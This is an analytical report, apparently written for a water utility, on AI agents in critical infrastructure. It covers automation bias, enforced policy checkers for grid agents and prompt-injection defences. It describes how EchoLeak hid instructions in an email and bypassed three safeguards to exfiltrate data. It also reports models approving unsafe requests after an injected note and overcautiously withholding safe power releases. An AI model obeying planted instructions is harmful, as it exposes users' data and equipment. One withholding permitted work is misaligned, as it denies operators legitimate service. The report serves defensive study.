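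The evidence closest to the utility's situation comes from industrial control rooms. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), AI support improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but could also make them less aware of the process as they came to depend on its guidance. Operators who normally perform better with the software might therefore perform worse when it fails. The system was not an LLM, so the result may not fully apply to LLMs.

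Medical researchers have measured the effect of wrong advice more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The suggestion was right for the first 10, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When it was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Even among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

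The suggestions in that experiment were only presented as coming from an AI product, and an error rate of 30 per cent would probably be unacceptable in a real one. Another experiment, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. People reading X-rays answered first, saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

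These figures allow a rough test of when advice is worth having. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change in accuracy is

13.4*p* − 4.8(1 − *p*)

The formula gives a positive result whenever *p* is above about 0.26, so even a poor adviser would seem to help, but it treats all errors alike. If following a wrong shutdown sequence does 100 times as much harm as following a right one does good, the 4.8 becomes 480, and the AI has to be right more than 97 per cent of the time for its advice to help. Although these numbers come from X-rays rather than pumps, they show why the same assistant may be useful for finding manuals but too dangerous for shutdown sequences.

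The evidence on LLMs specifically is more limited. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced LLM showed significant automation bias even when it was wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that readers are more likely to accept a fluent recommendation uncritically because it saves them the effort of working out an alternative. That is plausible, but none of the studies identified in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested the idea directly.

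Effort also affects whether people correct AI outside medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A dispatcher who can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it will probably approve too many orders.

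### Approval that catches errors

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic control in the UK, reports that controllers work safely with tools that are not completely dependable because they know where each tool tends to fail and have workarounds. The utility's technicians could work the same way if they learned, for example, that the assistant often confuses two models of pump. But an LLM's limits would be harder to learn than a conventional tool's, since its answers vary with the wording of the question and the provider may replace the model.

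Air traffic controllers also have alternatives to approving a recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out what effective oversight needs, describes controllers who can change or override it instead. The utility's dispatchers need the same choices, and need each one to take roughly the same amount of time.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can also help. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less easily misled. The assistant could ask a technician what she thinks is wrong with pump 7 before it shows its own diagnosis. This would add perhaps half a minute to each question, so the utility might reserve it for faults that could lead to work on live equipment.

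Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Having the relevant page of the controlled manual open beside the answer would therefore help the technician more than a paragraph of the model's reasons, because she could compare six steps in a minute.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), European law requires providers of certain AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this bias. A dispatcher who is aware of it can still approve an order without reading it after approving dozens of others that morning.

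To measure this, the utility could have a supervisor put a few plainly wrong orders into the dispatchers' queue once a week, block them from reaching a crew, and count how many the dispatchers reject. If the dispatchers approve half of the wrong orders, the approval step protects much less than it appears to on paper. The supervisor should test knowledge of shutdown sequences only in a training room, because a false sequence could hurt somebody if the block failed.

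### The cost of keeping people in charge

Careful approval takes time. If the assistant opened 60 orders a day and a dispatcher spent three minutes checking each, she would need three hours. At ten seconds each she would need ten minutes, but could do little more than glance at them. The utility could reduce the load by requiring approval only for orders above a certain cost or risk and checking a random sample of the rest.

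Human involvement can also produce worse results than a model would achieve alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to an LLM had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. People had trouble telling good advice from bad in both experiments, as these physicians apparently ignored much of the correct advice and the radiologists accepted much of the wrong advice.

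The trial used an older model, and newer ones would probably do even better on written cases, which strengthens the objection. But a wrong diagnosis in a written case harms nobody, and the case includes the relevant facts, while a pump may have a fault that no sensor records.

By keeping an LLM out of physical control, the utility loses only what the LLM could do beyond conventional automation, which already runs pumps and dosing equipment well. Other sectors have so far mostly used AI for advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support tools in an electricity control room, which offers operators plans to relieve overloaded lines. In the nuclear industry, language software has mainly sorted documents, detected anomalies, supported maintenance and answered questions about plant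 data, according to *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026).

Researchers are already testing LLMs in more ambitious advisory roles. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an LLM received live readings from an experimental rig and guided operators through a start-up in 5 per cent steps with 30-second pauses. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow. If such systems prove reliable over many years, an operator who only confirms each step will mostly add delay.

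The agencies recommend widening the permitted uses gradually. In a notice of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, even though OpenAI's models had just left a test environment and accessed another company's systems. It advised them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The joint guidance on agents adds that organisations should reduce autonomy after failures.

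This is reasonable, but the agencies do not say how much evidence would justify the next step. They also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A utility that followed their advice strictly could therefore keep its assistant at the lowest level for years, however well it performed. Proponents of policy-enforced agents hope to shorten that wait by relying on ordinary software, rather than a dispatcher, to block the actions an agent must never take.

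## The view that enforced technical limits can make AI actions safe

A program can check each work order against a fixed rule in milliseconds, and it applies the rule as consistently to the last order as to the first, which a tired dispatcher may not do. Some specialists would therefore let an AI agent act on infrastructure, provided that separate software, which the model cannot alter, checks every action before it takes effect.

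On this view, an AI system's actions can be safe even if the model hallucinates or obeys an attacker, because the checker blocks the harmful results. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes placing the checker between the agent and everything the agent can reach, and isolating it so that the agent cannot change or bypass the rules. Plant engineers already use this approach when they fit a cut-out that stops an overheating pump whatever the cause. But a cut-out only has to measure temperature and stop the pump. For an agent, somebody has to describe the harmful actions in advance, and the checker needs accurate data on the state of the plant.

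Rashid and colleagues offer a detailed design of this kind and map it to North American grid rules. They apply it to Grid-Guard, an imagined power transmission operator that uses the cloud to forecast demand, analyze smart-meter data, and run an agent that plans generation and bids in the energy market.

### The parts of the design

Every source of data, such as a meter or a substation controller, has a short-lived cryptographic credential. A gateway sets aside any reading without a valid credential for investigators to examine. The credential proves which device sent a reading, but a hacked controller can sign false readings until someone notices and revokes its credential.

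A statistical test then checks readings with valid credentials for the wrong format or an unusual pattern. Because an attacker can imitate a normal pattern, a physics check also compares the reported grid frequency with measurements from reference instruments elsewhere.

Before release, developers test each candidate model on inputs altered to cause errors, and they reject any candidate that is more vulnerable to these inputs than the current model, even if it is more accurate. They sign the approved model file and put it in a store that does not allow overwriting, so nobody can swap it between testing and use. The new model at first handles 5 to 10 per cent of live data. If it predicts a frequency outside 59 to 61 hertz, or commands a generator to exceed its rated output, the system restores the old model. The water utility would have to rely on its provider for most of these steps.

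The policy checker, which Rashid and colleagues call the Governance Sidecar, inspects each action the agent requests before it reaches any outside system. It loads its rules only from the write-once store, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot loosen them. The agent may send at most five control signals a minute and may bid at most 15 per cent above the average price of the past hour. If the checker fails, the system refuses every action.

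A timer also disconnects the AI from frequency control if the model takes more than 200 milliseconds to respond. Equipment on site then takes over, as it would if a sensor had failed.

### Three attacks at once

Rashid and colleagues try the design against an invented campaign with three phases:

| Phase | What happens | Intended effect | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A hacked substation controller reports a frequency 0.6 Hz below the normal 60 Hz | The forecast underestimates demand | The controller's credential is no longer valid, and reference instruments show a deviation below 0.05 Hz |
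| B | Costly requests delay each response by 340 milliseconds | The AI can no longer help correct the grid's frequency | The 200-millisecond cut-off |
| C | The misled agent bids $9,000 per megawatt-hour when the price is $42 | A large financial loss and a worse imbalance | The price limit of $48.30 |

The phases support one another. The false readings make the bid look justified, and the delay removes corrections that might have exposed the error. In the scenario, all three phases fail, and the grid's frequency stays stable without anyone intervening.

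However, Rashid and colleagues worked through the scenario without a running system. They say they injected the attacks "conceptually" and traced on paper how each part would respond. They acknowledge that the design has not been deployed in production or benchmarked empirically. The scenario therefore shows only that the parts would stop this particular campaign, which the designers wrote themselves, if each part worked as described.

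The paper also does not explain why a false drop in frequency would make a forecast underestimate demand. Frequency normally falls when demand exceeds supply, so a false drop should make the forecast overestimate demand, if it changes the forecast at all.

### Does the arithmetic hold?

A reading 0.6 Hz below normal is 59.4 Hz, which is within the paper's band of 59 to 61 Hz. The attacker chose it to resemble past variation, so it would also pass the statistical test. If nobody has noticed that the controller is hacked, only the cross-check against other instruments catches the false reading.

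The equation that Rashid and colleagues print for this check is wrong:

Δf ≈ −ΔP / (2H × f₀)

Here Δf is the deviation in frequency, ΔP is a sudden gap between supply and demand, f₀ is the normal frequency, and H is the grid's inertia, meaning the number of seconds for which the energy stored in its spinning machines could supply their full rated output. The standard swing equation gives a rate of change instead of a deviation. Leaving out the sign, and writing S for the combined rating of the machines, it is

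rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Suppose a 60 Hz grid has machines rated at a total of 100 gigavolt-amperes (roughly, gigawatts) and an inertia of 4 seconds, and suddenly loses 0.8 gigawatts of supply. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.8 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.06 Hz per second. At that rate it would fall 0.6 Hz in ten seconds, though in practice other generators would respond before then. On a grid a tenth of the size, the same loss would cause that drop in one second.

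The paper states that a deviation of 0.6 Hz would require an instantaneous change of 800 megawatts in load. Readers can't check this without knowing the size of the grid and how long the frequency took to fall, and the paper gives neither. Despite the mistake, the attacker's false reading can still be detected, because all parts of a connected grid run at nearly the same frequency. If the reference instruments are within 0.05 Hz of normal, subtraction is enough to show that a substation reporting a drop of 0.6 Hz is almost certainly wrong. But an engineer who built the check from the printed equation would set meaningless thresholds.

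The price rule easily stops the bid in the scenario, since $9,000 is 186 times the limit. A patient attacker would have the agent bid less. If the hourly average includes the agent's own bids, each accepted bid raises the limit for the next. In the extreme case, where the agent bids once an hour and its bid makes up the whole average, it could bid $48.30, then $55.55, and about $84 by the fifth hour, double the original price, without breaking the rule. An average of prices the agent cannot influence, together with a fixed ceiling, would prevent this. The rule can also be too strict, because market prices may rise by far more than 15 per cent in an hour during a real shortage, when the operator most needs to buy.

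Rashid and colleagues claim that the bid also breaks the five-signal rule, because the agent has already sent four signals that minute. But a fifth signal would reach the limit without exceeding it, so under the rules as they state them, only the price limit stops the bid.

### How fast is the control loop?

Rashid and colleagues base the 200-millisecond cut-off on automatic generation control (AGC), which adjusts generators continually to keep supply and demand in balance. They assume that one AGC loop takes 400 milliseconds and give half of it to the AI and half to the network and the generators. They attribute the timing requirement to a task force on cloud computing for power companies, which wrote *Practical Adoption of Cloud Computing in Power Systems* (2021).

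Grid operators describe a much slower loop. In Ontario, automatic generation control (AGC) reads its inputs every two seconds and sends new instructions every four, according to IESO's *Regulation Services through Automatic Generation Control* (2026). ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service* also describes four-second steps for the Texas grid, and IEEE's *Automatic generation control* gives a general range of two to four seconds.

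A delay of 340 milliseconds is less than a tenth of a four-second cycle. After the loss of 0.8 gigawatts, the frequency in the example grid would fall by only about 0.02 Hz in that time. If the four-second loop were split in half, as the paper splits its shorter one, the cut-off would be two seconds, and the attacker would have to delay the model about six times as long to trigger it. A cut-off that is too short also helps the attacker, because a small delay is then enough to remove the AI from control. AGC as these operators run it does not justify a 200-millisecond cut-off, though a faster control function might.

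The choice of fallback also needs attention. When the cut-off triggers, Grid-Guard hands frequency regulation to droop control, in which each generator raises its output in proportion to the fall in frequency. This quickly stops the fall, but frequency stays slightly low until AGC restores it. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) notes that failing to follow AGC signals affects the return to normal frequency.

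With a common droop setting, a generator goes from no load to full output as the frequency falls by 5 per cent, or 3 Hz. If every generator took part, the loss of 0.8 gigawatts would leave the example grid about 0.024 Hz low, which is a small error. On a grid a tenth of the size, the error would be 0.24 Hz. The paper keeps AGC on the operator's premises, so ordinary AGC without the AI would be a better fallback, with droop control alone as a last resort.

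### What a fixed rule can read

Grid-Guard's policy checker compares numbers, such as a price or a count of signals, with limits that engineers write in the Rego language. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that Rego rules operate on structured data and nobody yet has a formal language for rules about ordinary prose. Current products often use another language model to judge prose, which brings back the inconsistency that fixed rules were meant to remove.

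The water utility's work orders combine structured fields for the pump number, priority and date with a free-text field that tells the crew what to do. The checker could release an order automatically if the pump exists and has no open order, the priority is ordinary, and the day's total is still below 80. If a hidden instruction led to ten urgent orders, they would fail the priority check. Grid-Guard's limit of five a minute would offer little protection here, because it allows 300 orders an hour, and 60 might be normal for a whole day.

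None of these rules would catch a wrong shutdown step in the order's free-text field. The utility could replace that field with a citation to a page of the controlled manual. The checker could then confirm that the page exists, is current and describes the right pump. Crews would lose the assistant's summary of the fault, which is sometimes the most useful part of the order, but they would no longer follow instructions written by a model.

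Some designs apply stricter checks to more dangerous actions. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) describes a design that checks moderately important decisions against fixed bounds, sends more important ones to a different validator, and puts the most critical to a vote among several validators, excluding the agent that made the decision. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* likewise describes using fixed rules where they are clear and reserving more intensive analysis for actions whose effects depend on context.

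There is a little evidence from real use. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports eight months of production use with more than 20 agents, no unauthorised changes, and checks that took under 4 milliseconds. These are the developers' own figures, and they come from cloud computing infrastructure rather than physical equipment such as pumps or power lines. The lack of unauthorised changes means only that nothing got past the permissions, and an authorised change can still do harm.

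### Tests in simulated grids and control rooms

Several research groups have tested grid agents mainly on their engineering ability. *Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that LLM agents corrected violations of operating limits on standard test networks, using sandboxed trial runs and automatic rollback. In *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), an agent chose the right tool for 84 per cent of 50 simulated grid-connection requests. That accuracy may be acceptable in a planning study that an engineer will review, but hardly in live control. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a set of test tasks for such agents, hides the scoring from them and requires repeated trials, because one success is not enough for critical infrastructure.

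*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a checker that simulates each proposed action on a grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and releases only actions that keep the grid within its limits. A program standing in for a misled LLM proposed 500 randomly generated actions under simulated attack, of which 421 were unsafe.

| Check | Unsafe actions released, out of 421 |
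|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Correct format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 210 |
| Simulation of the action's effect | 0 |

Rafy makes clear that the perfect score came partly from the set-up, because the checker and the scoring used the same model of the grid. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the measured loads, the checker accepted 5.63 per cent of unsafe actions. When the real power lines could carry 20 per cent less than the checker's records showed, it accepted 30.09 per cent. Its simulation took well under a millisecond, which was fast enough for a grid this small.

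Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when an attacker falsifies the data. In a simulated network with 123 buses and 26 solar installations, the requests were to let some installations export more power, which raises the voltage. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit. Under carefully designed false data, a conventional checker approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests, even with a standard test for bad data. The checker agreed with the agent because both relied on the same false readings.

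Stricter limits worked poorly. A checker with a 1 per cent safety margin approved 22 per cent of unsafe requests under attack, and without an attack it rejected every safe one. Xia got better results with a checker that took readings from four electricity meters outside the attacker's control, added the predicted rise in voltage, and tried part of the change before approving the rest. It approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests but rejected 22 per cent of safe ones. It would reject fewer safe requests if they were further from the limit.

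Attacks tailored to the new checker were more successful. In one version, the checker predicted the voltage rise partly from the solar installations' own reports, and tailored attacks got 87 per cent of unsafe requests through. Xia cut this to 20 per cent by making the prediction start from the operator's own settings. Independent meters were therefore not enough while an attacker could still manipulate another input to the safety calculation.

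A water utility that let an agent adjust chlorine doses would face the same problem. If a false low reading led the agent to request a higher dose, a checker using the same analyser would approve it. The utility would need a second analyser with a separate connection, and someone would have to compare the two regularly, because an analyser that has drifted out of calibration could also give the checker false readings.

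Xia also ran 1,500 trials with three Claude models as the agent. The models usually checked the independent meters on their own, and false data alone never led them to approve an unsafe request in full. After Xia inserted a note claiming that verification was unnecessary, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests in full and Sonnet 5.5 approved one, while Opus 5.5 ignored the note. The enforced checker would have prevented seven violations and caused none if it had been applied to the decisions the models made without a checker.

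In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the checker as a tool, and did so in at least 93 per cent of trials. Making the check compulsory did not reduce their violations, because the checker had passed nearly all of the remaining unsafe actions. It made a large difference only for a simple script that never called the checker. The script caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, but under the compulsory check it released no power. Enforcement therefore protects against a careless or misled agent, but it cannot make up for a checker that misses unsafe actions.

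The Claude models were also very cautious. Without a checker, they carried out only 68 to 76 per cent of the power release requested in safe cases. A script that trusted its data, combined with the enforced checker, carried out 96 per cent, though slightly more unsafe requests got through. An operator might reasonably ask whether a task this narrow needs a language model.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of LLMs in a simulated nuclear control room. In each run, one model played all five staff roles while an attacker sent messages from outside, and the team failed if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions. When the same 149 attack sessions were replayed against four models, the team failed in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. Every run included some enforcement, because fixed rules determined which actions needed approval.

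In separate runs with fresh attacks, ten optional safeguards reduced the failure rate from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, but the rate rose slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent. The safeguards covered matters such as roles, signatures and cited procedures, and none simulated what an action would do to the plant. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Claude model more often expressed harmful decisions in loose prose, which the rules could not classify. The water utility's free-text field creates the same problem.

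The replayed sessions give some support to voting. Fifty of them defeated at least one model but none defeated all four, so a panel requiring unanimous agreement would have blocked every one. An attacker who knew about the panel could adapt, and the plant was a text simulation run with fairly small models, so these percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for a real control room.

### An objection from the cautious agencies

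CISA and its partners advise that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions in OT, which counts against Grid-Guard if the agent's signals affect safety. The agencies also warn of safety-process bypasses and of process models that drift over time. Drift is a problem for the checker as well as the AI, because a plant changes as equipment wears out and staff replace it. Rafy's result with outdated line ratings shows how badly a checker can perform when its records no longer match the plant.

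Rashid and colleagues do not reply to the agencies directly. Judging from their design, they would probably answer that the LLM makes no safety decisions, because fixed rules decide which actions may proceed and conventional equipment takes over when something fails. They claim this makes AI failures "no more dangerous than the deterministic systems the AI augments".

The claim is plausible when the AI is slow, silent or asking for something the rules forbid. It is much weaker when the AI does the wrong thing within its limits. An agent that sends five bad signals a minute can send 300 in an hour that conventional equipment would not have sent, and the checker may pass them all.

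Letting an agent act also requires a network path from the cloud to the plant. Grid-Guard allows traffic from the cloud to selected connectors on the operator's control system, whereas the water utility's one-way export allows none. To let the assistant adjust chlorine doses in place of automation that already works, the utility would have to open such a path. A flaw in the checker or the connector could then give an attacker access to the dosing equipment.

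Work orders are a better place to start, because a dispatcher can still cancel a wrong one and fixed rules can check most of the fields. If routine orders went through automatically, the dispatcher would have time to read the few that the rules hold back.

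## Can applications resist instructions hidden in the text they read?

Rules that hold back suspicious work orders take effect only after the model has made an improper request. The water utility would need fewer of these rules if its assistant could read a contractor's note without following instructions in it. People who want to extend existing controls mostly assume it can't, and limit what a misled model can access. People who want new specifications reply that a misled model can do harm even with its legitimate access. Resistance to such instructions also affects whether agents may act, since few operators would let an agent open valves if instructions in a stranger's file could make it do so.

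### Commands and data in one stream

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent because they receive instructions and documents together. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions in a document, but it cannot guarantee that the model never will.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. He says they should rely mainly on limits in ordinary software, and that a language model may be a poor choice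 for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument shows that nobody can guarantee a model will ignore hidden instructions, but not how often a model will follow them. A low enough rate might be acceptable in an application that books inspections, though not in one that controls chlorine dosing.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, by sending an employee one email. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is known as EchoLeak.

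Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack worked. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. When she later asked it a question about her work, it could retrieve the attacker's email together with internal material and follow the instructions hidden in the email. Its answer then referred to an image at an outside address, and that address contained the internal data. Her software fetched the image without her clicking on anything, which sent the data to the attacker.

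Microsoft had three defences along this path: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for loading images. The researchers got past all three, and they bypassed the last using a Microsoft service that was on the approved list.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop it from using outside messages for some answers.

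Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customer attacked through the flaw, but the demonstration is still better evidence than a laboratory benchmark because the researchers defeated the defences of a product that companies were using.

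The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own browser and network logs might have contained no trace of it. An operator whose hosted assistant can browse the web would have the same gap in its monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Filters, warnings and training

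The most common defences are meant to make hidden instructions less likely to work. The provider trains the model to resist them, and either the provider or the customer can scan incoming text with a filter or give the model a standing instruction to ignore commands in documents.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 11 models with public weights, including the company's own, Beam. In each of 949 trials per model, a tool returned text containing the same kind of planted message. The attack never succeeded against two of the models but succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time against Inkling 1T. A short standing instruction to treat retrieved text as data cut that rate to 1.1 per cent without changing how many ordinary tasks Inkling completed. The instruction was less effective for GPT-OSS-120B, which still followed the planted message in 11.6 per cent of trials on a second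 set of tasks.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, many of them older, on long computing tasks. Attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average when another language model judged the results, and 15.4 per cent when fixed checks did. On a harder subset, attacks succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time without defences. Separate classifiers built to screen chat reduced this to about 44 per cent, while a warning in the prompt reduced it to 14.3 per cent. A utility may therefore get less protection from buying a general-purpose filter than from adding a warning to the prompt.

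Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection attacks on its own models, and these rates have fallen quickly. For Opus 4.5 in a web browser, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0 per cent for the model alone and 1.4 per cent with its improved safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

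A result of zero in 129 is encouraging, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. None of these tests involved a maintenance assistant reading suppliers' manuals.

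Attackers who adapt to filters and training generally get past them far more often than fixed attacks do. Beam followed a fixed message in only 3.1 per cent of trials. When Gray Swan then used a program that could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario, single attempts rarely worked, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

### Five hundred attempts

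Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks and an attacker makes 500 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3 per cent. On average, five would get through. David C's advice to limit the damage follows naturally from this sum.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If the attacker sends the same message 500 times and the filter always classifies it the same way, either all 500 succeed or all 500 fail, and the chance of a breach stays at 1 per cent. Most attacks fall between this case and full independence, because attackers vary the wording but reuse the same few ideas, and some targets are harder than others.

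Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how much this matters:

| Attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The simple sum is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success for 100, probably because almost nothing the attacker tries works in some scenarios. The attacker still eventually succeeded in most cases.

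Dependence can also help an attacker, who may learn from each failure or reuse a success elsewhere. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so one good attack may work against many operators. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, so operators would probably experience lower rates.

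### Planning before reading

A more ambitious defence lets a model decide what to do before any untrusted text can influence it. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed the best-known design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

Suppose the technician asks the assistant to find out why pump 7 is hot and to book an inspection if the manual advises one. A "privileged" model receives only her request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that searches the index for pump 7, checks whether the passages advise an inspection, opens one ordinary work order if they do, and shows a summary. The interpreter runs the program and passes the retrieved text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns "yes" or "no" and a summary.

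Instructions in the contractor's note to open ten urgent orders have no effect on the program, because the privileged model has already written it. An attacker might still turn a "no" into a "yes" and cause one unnecessary inspection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the untrusted text selects among steps already in the plan but cannot add one.

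An attacker could also change the data that goes into a permitted step, such as the recipient of a message. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action. The utility could, for example, refuse any work order that would reveal text from a network diagram to a contractor.

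Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes scores from earlier work in which CaMeL, using o4-mini-high, let through one attack in 963. It completed between 62.5 and 81.4 per cent of tasks, depending on the type of task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it let through no attacks but completed only 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks. An early survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

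Later tests confirm that CaMeL stops almost all attacks, but they find a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded with two models, and usefulness was roughly 40 per cent. Both papers propose rival designs and may not have set up CaMeL as well as its inventors would, but both found strong security and low usefulness.

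Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write its program before search results are available, so it can't easily handle a request such as "read the manual and do what it recommends". In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents, which handled code repositories, shopping and daily errands, because it could not plan the tasks fully in advance.

This part of the loss seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without its policies on AssetOpsBench. Of these tests, it is the closest to the utility's work because it consists of industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

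The policies further reduce how many tasks models complete, and better models have not removed this loss so far. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), four recent models each completed 13 to 17 of 21 messaging tasks with the policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's policies were strict enough to make many tasks impossible. An operator could loosen the policies for its own work, but each exception gives an attacker more opportunity to manipulate data.

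CaMeL can also fail when several protected agents work together. If the utility used one agent to search and another to open orders, the first might pass on a summary containing hidden text, and the second would treat it as a trusted request. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately. All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another in this way. Their extended version sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test with fixed attacks provides little evidence of how much the design adds to the best current models.

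### Taking something away

EchoLeak required a single application that read an outsider's text, had access to private data and could send that data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped it. This defence is crude, but it does not depend on recognising an attack or planning a task in advance.

David C recommends reducing a model's tool privileges to those of any party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion. The pump manufacturer has no right to open work orders at the utility, so the application should switch off the work-order tool whenever the prompt contains a manufacturer's file. The technician could still open the order herself with a button that fills in the pump number and date from her own screen.

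Removing tools automatically can stop an agent from completing its tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that removes tools an agent does not seem to need. On simulated banking tasks, it cut the attack rate from 4.3 per cent to zero, but task completion fell from 86.6 to 25.0 per cent. Hardening the prompt left an attack rate of 1.9 per cent with no loss of usefulness. The utility's assistant has only one tool, so its developers can decide by hand when to remove it, which would probably reduce its usefulness much less.

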